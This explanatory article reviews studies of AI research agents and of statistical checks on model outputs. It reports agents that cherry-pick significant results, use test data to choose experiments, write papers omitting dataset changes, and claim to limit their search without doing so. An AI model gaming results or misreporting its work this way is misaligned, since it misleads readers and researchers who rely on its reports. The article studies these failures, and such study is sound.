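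In the metrics test, Luo and colleagues gave each system two equally good measures of accuracy and altered the test labels so that one gave a lower score. When the task description listed a measure called SWA first, Agent Laboratory reported only SWA in all 20 runs, including the ten where SWA gave the lower score. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and chose its own instead. Luo and colleagues found no sign of deliberate misuse, but someone reading an agent's paper can't tell whether it chose a measure arbitrarily or to make its results look better.

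The last test revealed the clearest fault, which was using test data to choose between experiments. Both systems try several versions of an experiment and automatically judge which one to take further. The researchers took sets of five versions, ranked by their scores on training and validation data, and reversed the test scores so that the top-ranked version had the worst test score. This would not have changed the choices of a system that kept its test data for the final evaluation.

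| Version chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best version | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst version | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best version | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst version | 0.0% | 49.0% |

This inflates a reported score more when the test set is small. If five versions are all truly 70% accurate, the highest score among them will average about 75% on a test of 100 cases, through luck alone. On 10,000 cases, the number in this experiment, it will average only about half a percentage point above 70%.

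### What the logs and code reveal

Luo and colleagues then checked whether an auditor could find the faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify the ones that did. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | With logs and code as well |
|---|---|---|
| Convenient benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
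| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after seeing results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did no better than chance when given only the paper. A human expert might have done better, but some of the evidence, such as an experiment that the system ran and dropped, appears only in the logs.

An accuracy of 74% is still too low for an automatic verdict. Given logs and code, the auditor caught 78.3% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30.0% of the sound ones. If one paper in ten had a given fault, only about 22% of the auditor's warnings would be correct. The researchers planted some of the faults by editing the code and logs, and those may be easier to find than faults that arise naturally. Both AI scientist systems ran on models that are now old, so the rates may not apply to newer ones.

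### Many agents, one dataset

A study can also mislead when every step is defensible. In a 2018 project, 29 research teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The teams had made different but reasonable choices, such as which other factors to adjust for. A reader who saw only one team's paper would not have known how much the result depended on those choices.

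*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) repeated the exercise with AI agents on the football data and two other datasets. Every agent was told exactly which quantity to estimate, so that agents could not disagree merely by measuring different things. Across 4,946 runs with four language models, the agents still often reached opposite conclusions. On a question about television news and political views, even the estimates that passed a check by an AI auditor ranged from negative to positive.

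The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rejected a third of all runs for faults such as invented results. It was also one of the four analysts, and its own runs were rejected least often, at 18%. It may have been the best analyst, or it may have favoured work like its own when auditing.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, traced disagreements between AI agents to particular choices the agents made. They had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large American stock fund between 2015 and 2024. One was about whether trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it rose by 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6% a year. Both findings are right, because the price of a share rose over the period. This one choice accounted for 95% of the variation between agents.

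The choice also depended on the model. Of 35 Codex agents, 34 counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. On a hypothesis about market efficiency, 87% of agents running Claude Sonnet used one family of measures, while every agent running Claude Opus used another. The model a researcher subscribes to can therefore affect whether a paper describes growing or shrinking trade. A researcher who reran the same model would often miss the disagreement.

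Gao and Xiao next had AI reviewers comment on each report. After the comments, 42% of the agents changed their measure, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. Then the agents saw the five top-rated reports, and on some measures the spread shrank by 80% to 99%. This narrower spread is weak evidence of better analysis, because on trading volume the agents switched in both directions: 87% of those that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were imitating the reports they had read.

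The agents also left out some methods that people use. In the original study, 58% of the 164 human teams measured change from one period to the next, but all 150 agents fitted a trend line instead. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged this.

### Conclusions that follow the request

Bertran and colleagues also varied what they told the agents about the hypothesis. Some prompts called it implausible, some were neutral, and some called it plausible. Two others asked the agent to look for supporting analyses, and the stronger of these openly encouraged searching for a significant result. The share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most insistent prompt than with the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible made only a modest difference.

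The auditor rejected 57% of runs under the most insistent prompt and 23% under the neutral one. So it detected many of the abuses, but conclusions still shifted in the runs it approved.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports the shift at a different stage, after the estimates were complete. The researchers ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied. On most outcomes, the agents' estimates were distributed much like the human ones. Most estimates from both agents and humans could not be distinguished from zero (77% for Claude Code, 61% for Codex, and 59% for a sample of 20 human teams).

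Giving the agents the persona of a researcher opposed to immigration changed their methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. But when the prompt told the agent to select results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs instead of 10%, though its estimates hardly changed. It did this by leaving out the rule for deciding whether the estimates supported the hypothesis, such as requiring that most of them be negative and significant.

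Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run that it could choose from, and roughly ten were significant in the direction of the hypothesis. A paper that reported only those ten could mislead readers even if every number in it were correct. Claude Code did what the prompt asked, but the paper's readers don't know that, while the person who wrote the prompt does.

Unlike those two studies, *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) could check which conclusions were true, because it used simulated data. The data covered 50 imaginary hospitals, 18 of which had merged, and the researchers knew how the mergers had affected prices. They gave the data to 14 language models, sometimes with cues about which result the requester would welcome. The cues added no evidence, so a reliable analyst would ignore them. Yet the leading models that were most often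 right without the cues were often the ones whose conclusions shifted most when the cues were added.

Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model finds more ways to analyse the data and is better at inferring what the requester wants. This is plausible, but part of the pattern could arise because a model that is right 90% of the time can lose up to 90 points, while one that is right 20% of the time can lose at most 20. Fourteen models are also a small sample for a claim about models in general.

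The three studies differ on how much pressure it takes to change a conclusion. Stating a belief about the hypothesis had little effect in the first two, but hinting at which result would be welcome was enough in the third. The models, tasks and wording all varied, and any of these could explain the difference. Explicitly asking the agent to support the hypothesis had a large effect in both studies that tried it, so the prompt is as important to a reader as the code.

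### Reporting the best of many

An agent can also go wrong without any pressure, by trying several analyses and reporting the one that looks best. When there is no real effect, a single valid test still gives a significant result (a p-value below 0.05) 5% of the time. If an agent runs 20 independent analyses of pure noise, the chance that at least one is significant is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, which lowers the figure, but it stays above 5% unless they are all equivalent.

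The standard remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of analyses. For 20 analyses, 0.05 becomes 0.0025, which brings the chance of a false finding back to just under 5%. But this requires knowing that there were 20 analyses, and the paper may mention only one. Counting them is also hard, because an agent that looks at a chart and decides to study teenagers has rejected the other age groups without testing them.

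Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 the lowest and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. Reporting the best of about 15 independent analyses would give a rate of 54%, and reporting the best of about 41 would give 88%. Some agents corrected for multiple tests themselves, but this did not solve the problem because they had already used the data to decide which tests to count.

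### Replaying the agent

A human analyst can't forget a dataset and start again, but an agent can. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how far an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result. Suppose an agent studies the minimum wage, chooses to focus on teenagers, and reports a p-value of 0.03. The method has four steps:

1. Draw many smaller random samples from the original data.
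2. Run the agent's saved code on each one, and separate the samples where the p-value is 0.03 or lower from the rest.
3. Start the agent afresh on samples from both groups, with the original prompt, and record how often it chooses the same analysis.
4. Use the two rates to correct the p-value.

If *a* is the rate in the favourable group and *b* the rate in the other, the correction is

corrected p = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

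Say the agent chooses teenagers on 80% of the favourable samples and 20% of the others. If the minimum wage has no effect, about 30 of 1,000 datasets will still give a p-value of 0.03 or lower, and the agent will choose teenagers in 24 of those. It will also choose teenagers in 194 of the other 970. So 24 of the 218 datasets where it reports on teenagers, or 11%, have a p-value this low. The corrected p-value is 0.11, and the finding is no longer significant. If the agent had chosen teenagers equally often in both groups, the p-value would have stayed at 0.03.

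In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5%. The researchers also tried it on data from published studies. With data from a 1994 study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. With data on immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it returned to its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's statement that it limited its search is therefore not good evidence that it did.

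The method does not require any theory of how the agent searches, which is a real advantage when models change every few months. But it does rest on several assumptions:

- The researcher wrote the prompt without looking at the data and did not revise it afterwards.
- The data consist of independent units, such as separate people or whole companies. Time series are excluded.
- The agent's preference for favourable results is about as strong on the smaller samples as on the full data.
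- The agent chooses the same analysis often enough to measure. A request to "find something interesting" may lead to a different one each time.
- The agent's code is correct, and the agent accurately describes what it did and recognises when two analyses match.

The first assumption excludes much ordinary use. For example, a researcher may read the agent's result and ask it to try again without the outliers, and nobody can replay that choice. The third assumption is hard to check because an effect strong enough to steer the agent in 10,000 cases may be undetectable in 500.

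Luo and colleagues' results cast doubt on the last assumption, since both of their systems sometimes wrote papers that did not mention a change of dataset. Better models may report more faithfully, and Gunsilius and colleagues suggest having a stronger model review the matches. Even then, the method corrects only for selection, so if the code drops the wrong patients, the corrected p-value will still be wrong.

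*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) proposes a different check. As Gunsilius and colleagues describe it, agents with contrasting personas analyse the same data, and the researcher measures how unusual the original result is compared with theirs. This can expose an unusual analysis, but it can't show whether a finding is due to chance, because all the agents may be fitting the same noise. The measurement also depends on which personas are chosen.

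### Where agents did well

The best results come from tasks with a settled method. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, published in September 2026, Wu, Fu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on data from 7,802 eyes treated for a retinal disease. Experts had already analysed the data and released their code, so the researchers could check each step. They ran the agent 27 times. In nine runs it had to propose research questions, in nine it had to write and carry out an analysis plan, and in nine it received a finished plan.

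The agent asked clinically sensible questions, which averaged 4.2 out of 5 for importance and 3.0 for novelty. All nine of its plans used the right statistical framework. In the 17 analyses that finished, its estimates of how long patients took to reach each outcome were nearly identical. The numbers in its results text almost always matched its logs.

The errors were in the code and in the final interpretation. A good plan did not predict correct code. The researchers advise experts to check how the agent decides which patients to include and how it builds its statistical formulas. Only eight of the 17 written summaries were fully satisfactory, and two contained clinically important errors. One run crashed and restarted without reporting it.

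Independent runs in the same mode also repeated the same errors. A cautious doctor might run the agent three times and trust the result if all three runs agreed, but here the doctor would have accepted the errors along with the correct results, because agreement between runs shows only that the agent is consistent.

Agents are also good at reproducing published work when the original researchers share enough of it. Alizadeh and colleagues asked both agents to reproduce 72 numerical results from a study of immigration. With the original code, the agents matched essentially all of them. With only a description of the methods, they almost never matched the exact numbers, though Claude Code got the direction and significance right for 69% of the results and Codex for 78%. Many of the remaining errors came from details the study had never described, such as how to treat a value that stood for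 missing income.

Human analysts have weaknesses that agents may lack. Menkveld (2026), who led the study with 164 teams, compared human and AI estimates and found extreme negative values, beyond −100,000%, only among the human ones.

Gao and Xiao's most promising use of agents is to reveal the hidden choices in an analysis. For each of ten published papers from a management journal, one agent listed the defensible ways to do the analysis, a second rejected the invalid ones before seeing any results, and a third ran a selection of the rest. Other agents checked the code and wrote the report. The agents reproduced the main estimates of all ten papers at a median cost of $56 each. Across the alternative analyses, the direction of the published effect usually held, but its statistical significance often did not. For two papers, no alternative analysis supported the published conclusion.

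Those two papers may still be right, because the outcome in both depended on a stricter statistical method that the agents preferred, and experts may disagree with that preference. The agents also made errors. One labelled an invalid procedure a randomisation test, and another built a check that the effect under study had contaminated. Both errors would have given believable numbers, and a separate agent that reviewed the code caught them before the human reviewers did.

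## How much checking is enough before a scientific result rests on the model?

If researchers checked every output of an AI system by hand, the system would save them no work. They check a sample instead, and its size limits what they can conclude about the outputs they didn't check.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system passes 300 tests without a failure. Its true failure rate may still be above zero, since even a system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 74% chance of passing them all. If the failure rate is p and the n tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound:

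p ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, researchers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. That still allows 1,000 failures in 100,000 uses. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, they would need 30,000 tests without a failure. A single failure in n tests raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written for surgeons, credits the rule to the statistician James Hanley, who published it in 1983. The paper warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

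The bound is a cautious limit, and using it as an estimate can lead to bad decisions. If an older system fails in 0.5% of uses, someone who assumed that the new system fails in 1% would keep the older one, even though the new one is probably better. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend a Bayesian estimate, which combines the test results with a prior, meaning how likely each failure rate seemed before testing. They want the prior to include whatever people already know, because priors meant to express no opinion can give different estimates. After 300 clean tests, two common priors of this kind give average failure rates of 0.33% and 0.17%.

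### Tests that prove less

The rule assumes independent tests. If the 300 tests are images from 30 patients, and the model gets each patient's ten images either all right or all wrong, the researchers have only 30 independent tests and the bound is about 10%.

The tests also have to be representative. Suppose 5% of the images in real use come from an old scanner that the tests left out. The clean record limits the failure rate to 1% on the other images, but the model could fail on every image from the old scanner, which would make the overall rate almost 6%. If whoever scores the tests notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

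Stress tests can reveal such failures sooner, but not how often they will occur in use.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Developers may test a language model on a few thousand questions before it answers billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures at a larger scale from a small test. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that got a safe answer in the test may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. Their method uses those chances:

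1. Estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each test question, by asking it many times or by reading the probability of a particular answer from the model's calculations.
2. Take the ten questions with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of how rare such questions are.
4. Extend the line to the number of questions expected in use.

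Suppose the worst question in ten produces a harmful answer once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 100 does so once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, the worst question in 100,000 will produce a harmful answer about 6.5% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the probability of a harmful answer to the worst of up to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test questions instead of the worst ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

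A factor of ten is a wide margin, because a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. The researchers never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and they drew the test questions and later questions from the same source. The method therefore helps when there are too few tests, but it can't correct for a scanner the tests left out.

### Correcting a result for the model's errors

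Many scientific results depend on an average over thousands of outputs. A few wrong outputs may not matter, but errors that don't cancel out can bias the average. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to measure the errors on a small hand-checked sample and remove their effect from the result. The method works with any model, however opaque, because it needs only the model's outputs and the hand-checked sample.

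For an average, the formula is

estimate = average prediction on the large set + average of (truth − prediction) on the checked set

With N cases in the large set and n in the checked set, the variance of the estimate is

var(prediction)/N + var(truth − prediction)/n

and the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 images as positive. Researchers draw another 400 images at random from the same source and check them by hand. In 8% of the 400, the model's label is a false positive, and in 2% it is a false negative. The model's positive rate on the 400 is therefore 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 30% − 6% = 24%.

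The variance of the predictions is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The errors are −1, 0 or +1, and their variance is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The variance of the estimate is therefore 0.21/10,000 + 0.0964/400 ≈ 0.00026, which gives a margin of about 3.2 points.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels, uncorrected | 30% | 29.1% to 30.9% |
| 400 hand labels alone | 24% | 19.8% to 28.2% |
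| Model's labels, corrected | 24% | 20.8% to 27.2% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest and doesn't contain 24%. It accounts for sampling error but not for errors in the labels, so labelling more images would only narrow it around the wrong number. The model labels 90% of the images correctly, which many people would consider good enough.

The corrected interval is about as narrow as one computed from 700 hand labels, so the model has saved the researchers about 300 of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues measured such savings on real data by counting the hand labels needed to establish a finding.

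| Question | Hand labels alone | With the model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are chemically modified sites more common in disordered parts of proteins? | 799 | 316 | 60% |
| Do more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms? | 449 | 189 | 58% |
| Has the Amazon lost forest? | 35 | 21 | 40% |
| Is median gene expression above a set level? | 900 | 764 | 15% |

In every application, the uncorrected interval missed the true value. The protein question came from a published study that had treated AlphaFold's predicted structures as measurements, which significantly overstated the association.

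### How much a model can save

A model can be very accurate and still save little hand labeling. Suppose only 2% of images are positive, and a model detects 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It is about 95% accurate, but most of its positive labels are wrong. The correction described above would give an interval about 1.6 times as wide as the one from hand labels alone, so the researchers would do better to ignore the model.

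*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the predictions a weight, λ, estimated from the checked sample:

estimate = average truth on the checked set + λ × (average prediction on the large set − average prediction on the checked set)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the model. In the example with 10,000 images, the best λ is about 0.68, which narrows the interval to 21.2–26.8%. About 890 hand labels alone would give the same precision.

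*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning a study. The share of hand labels a model saves is roughly R², the squared correlation between its predictions and the truth. R² is 0.57 for the model that is 90% accurate, but 0.23 for the one that is 95% accurate on rare positives. For an average like this one, R² is also the upper limit, so the first model can't replace more than 57% of the hand labels, however many images it labels.

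The weight is an estimate, and with few hand labels it can be a poor one. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) disputes the claim that *PPI++* always improves on hand labels alone, because the claim holds only for large samples. For normally distributed data, *PPI++* improves on hand labels alone only if the correlation between predictions and truth exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of hand labels. This threshold is about 0.24 with 20 hand labels and 0.05 with 400. The paper also shows that using the same labels to choose the weight and calculate the interval tends to make the interval too narrow. Splitting the labels into two halves, and using each half to set the weight for the other, avoids this.

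### When the correction fails

The correction is reliable only if the checked images are representative of the rest. Suppose the researchers check 400 unusually clear images, on which the model makes fewer mistakes, with 3% false positives and 1% false negatives. The corrected estimate is then 28%, with an interval of about 25.9% to 30.1%, which still excludes the right answer.

Researchers can check a larger share of the cases the model is unsure about, provided they know each case's chance of selection and weight the results to match. They can't correct the results this way if somebody picked the sample by eye, because those chances are unknown.

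Wrong hand labels cause a similar error. People often accept mistaken AI advice. If the checkers see the model's label first and accept half of its mistakes, the average error appears to be −3% instead of −6%, and the estimate becomes 27%, with an interval of about 24.7% to 29.3%. Checkers should therefore label the images without seeing the model's answer.

The hand-checked cases also have to be ones the model didn't train on. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the method is valid only if the predictions are independent of the data used for the correction. For researchers with too few labels to set some aside, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) proposes training several models, each on part of the labelled data, and measuring each model's errors on the part it didn't see.

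Even a valid correction applies only to the average. About 800 of the 3,000 images that the model labelled positive are false positives, and nobody knows which ones. The correction would not help a doctor who treated patients based on individual labels.

### Language models as annotators

Social scientists often need labels for thousands of texts, such as whether each speech discusses the economy. Research assistants used to do this work, and language models now do much of it. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on the practice. Of these, 85 recommended using language models, at least under some conditions, but 48 of those didn't address how to validate the model.

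A highly accurate model can still create a false difference between groups. Suppose 20% of speeches by each of two parties discuss the economy. A model wrongly labels 5% of party A's speeches as economic and 5% of party B's as not economic. It is 95% accurate for both parties, but it puts the share of economic speeches at 25% for A and 15% for B. This false difference would not be statistically significant with 100 speeches per party, but it would be highly significant with 1,000.

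Baumann and colleagues measured how often such errors change a conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, had 18 language models do them with several prompts each, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They compared the conclusions with those from the human labels. They call it "LLM hacking" when the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not anyone intends it.

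| Source of labels | Found an effect that wasn't there | Missed a real effect | Reversed a real effect | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

(The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect.)

Random labels rarely create a false effect because their errors affect every group equally. GPT-4o's labels created false effects more than three times as often, although they were far more accurate. On one task, some models scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure (weighted F1) but led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

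The 31% counts even borderline differences as wrong conclusions, such as a p-value of 0.049 from human labels and 0.051 from the model's labels, and errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold. By the same measure, using 1,000 human labels and no model led to the wrong conclusion about 20% of the time. None of the models dates from 2026, so current ones may do better, but the example with two parties shows why even a few errors can matter.

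A researcher could have deliberately produced a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, and reversed the direction of 68.3% of the real effects, just by choosing among the models and prompts in the study. A reader who saw only the chosen prompt could not detect this. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompts in advance and reporting every combination tried.

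With 100 human labels and no model, the rate of false effects was around 10%, compared with 30% or more when researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. Two correction methods related to prediction-powered inference also reduced false effects, but they raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mix. On average, 1,000 human labels alone did better than any method that used a model.

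This seems to conflict with the savings on galaxies and proteins. One likely reason is that the language models' labels were often only weakly related to the human ones, so there was little to gain, and estimating the correction from few labels added noise. A social scientist could check how strong the relationship is by collecting a pilot sample of human labels and calculating R² before deciding whether to use the model.

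That sample should also show where the errors occur. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) advises researchers to check the error rate for each class of label, and the effect on the final analysis, instead of relying on average accuracy. When nobody has trustworthy labels, *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) offers a correction that uses at least three imperfect labels for each text, which can come from people or different models. Such methods usually need the labellers to make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful for language models trained on much the same text.

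### Matching the checks to the use

How much checking is enough depends on how the model's answer will be used. If a laboratory will test the answer anyway, a mistake wastes one experiment, but if the answer goes straight into a published result, there may be no later step to catch a mistake.

| Use | Main cost of a mistake | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses | Time spent on a bad idea | Test each hypothesis on data that did not suggest it |
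| Screening candidates | Wasted experiments and missed candidates | Compare with a simple baseline on a clean split, test every candidate selected, and test a random sample of those rejected |
| Replacing measurements | A false result | Hand-check a random sample from every group compared, correct the result, and stress-test the model under the conditions of use |

Researchers can test a hypothesis suggested by a model they don't trust, just as they can test one that came from a dream. They only need to use different data, because the pattern that prompted the hypothesis will appear again in the data it came from.

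When a model screens compounds, laboratory tests of its selections catch the false positives, but the false negatives usually go unnoticed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 compounds work, each test costs $100, and the model selects 500 compounds, of which 40 work. Finding those 40 costs $50,000, compared with about $400,000 if compounds were tested at random. But 60 good compounds remain among the 9,500 rejected. Testing a random 300 of those would cost another $30,000, and even if none worked, the rejected compounds could still include about 95 good ones, by the rule of three. A company that needs only one promising drug can reasonably skip this check, but a regulator screening chemicals for toxicity can't, because the toxic chemicals the model misses could harm people.

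When a model replaces measurements, the number of hand checks should depend on the claim. In the example with 10,000 images, 400 hand checks are enough to support the claim that fewer than 30% are positive. To support the claim that fewer than 25% are positive, the researchers would need about 4,200 hand checks, or about 7,000 without the model.

The savings from fewer hand checks have to cover the cost of the model. With the weighted correction, 400 hand checks replaced about 890, saving 490. If a student can label an image for $2, that saves about $1,000, which may not pay for setting up the model and the correction. If each label requires a $1,000 biopsy, it saves about $490,000. The researchers also need a new checked sample whenever the model or the source of the images changes, because the old sample measured different errors.

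### What reporting standards require

Readers can judge whether the checking was sufficient only if the paper describes it. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *REFORMS*, offer a checklist for any field in which a model's performance is evidence for a scientific claim. Its 32 items ask researchers, among other things, to:

- state which population the claim is about, and why the data represent it
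- share the data, the code and a script that reproduces the results
- explain which cases they excluded and how they handled missing data
- describe every model they trained, not just the best one

The checklist also covers data leakage, uncertainty and the limits of the claim. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that when a result is easy to verify, for example by testing a new drug's properties in a laboratory, verifying it may be more useful than completing the checklist.

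Medicine has its own standard for models that predict a diagnosis or outcome, the 27-item *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024). Researchers have to justify the number of patients, describe any differences between the development and evaluation data, and report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. They also have to explain how users should handle poor or missing input, an explanation that many of the medical image models described earlier would have needed.

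Both are standards for reporting, so a paper can satisfy every item and still describe a bad model. Collins and colleagues say their checklist is not a tool for judging quality, and refer readers to a separate tool, PROBAST, for that.

All the journals of JMIR Publications, a publisher of digital health research, have adopted one such checklist, CREMLS, according to *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Models (CREMLS)*. Use elsewhere is inconsistent. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, which proposes a checklist for studies that use language models to summarise medical text, describes a review of 216 publications, 211 of which didn't refer to any reporting standard. The risk of bias was high in 192, mainly because they didn't adequately document the prompts, model version or evaluation method.
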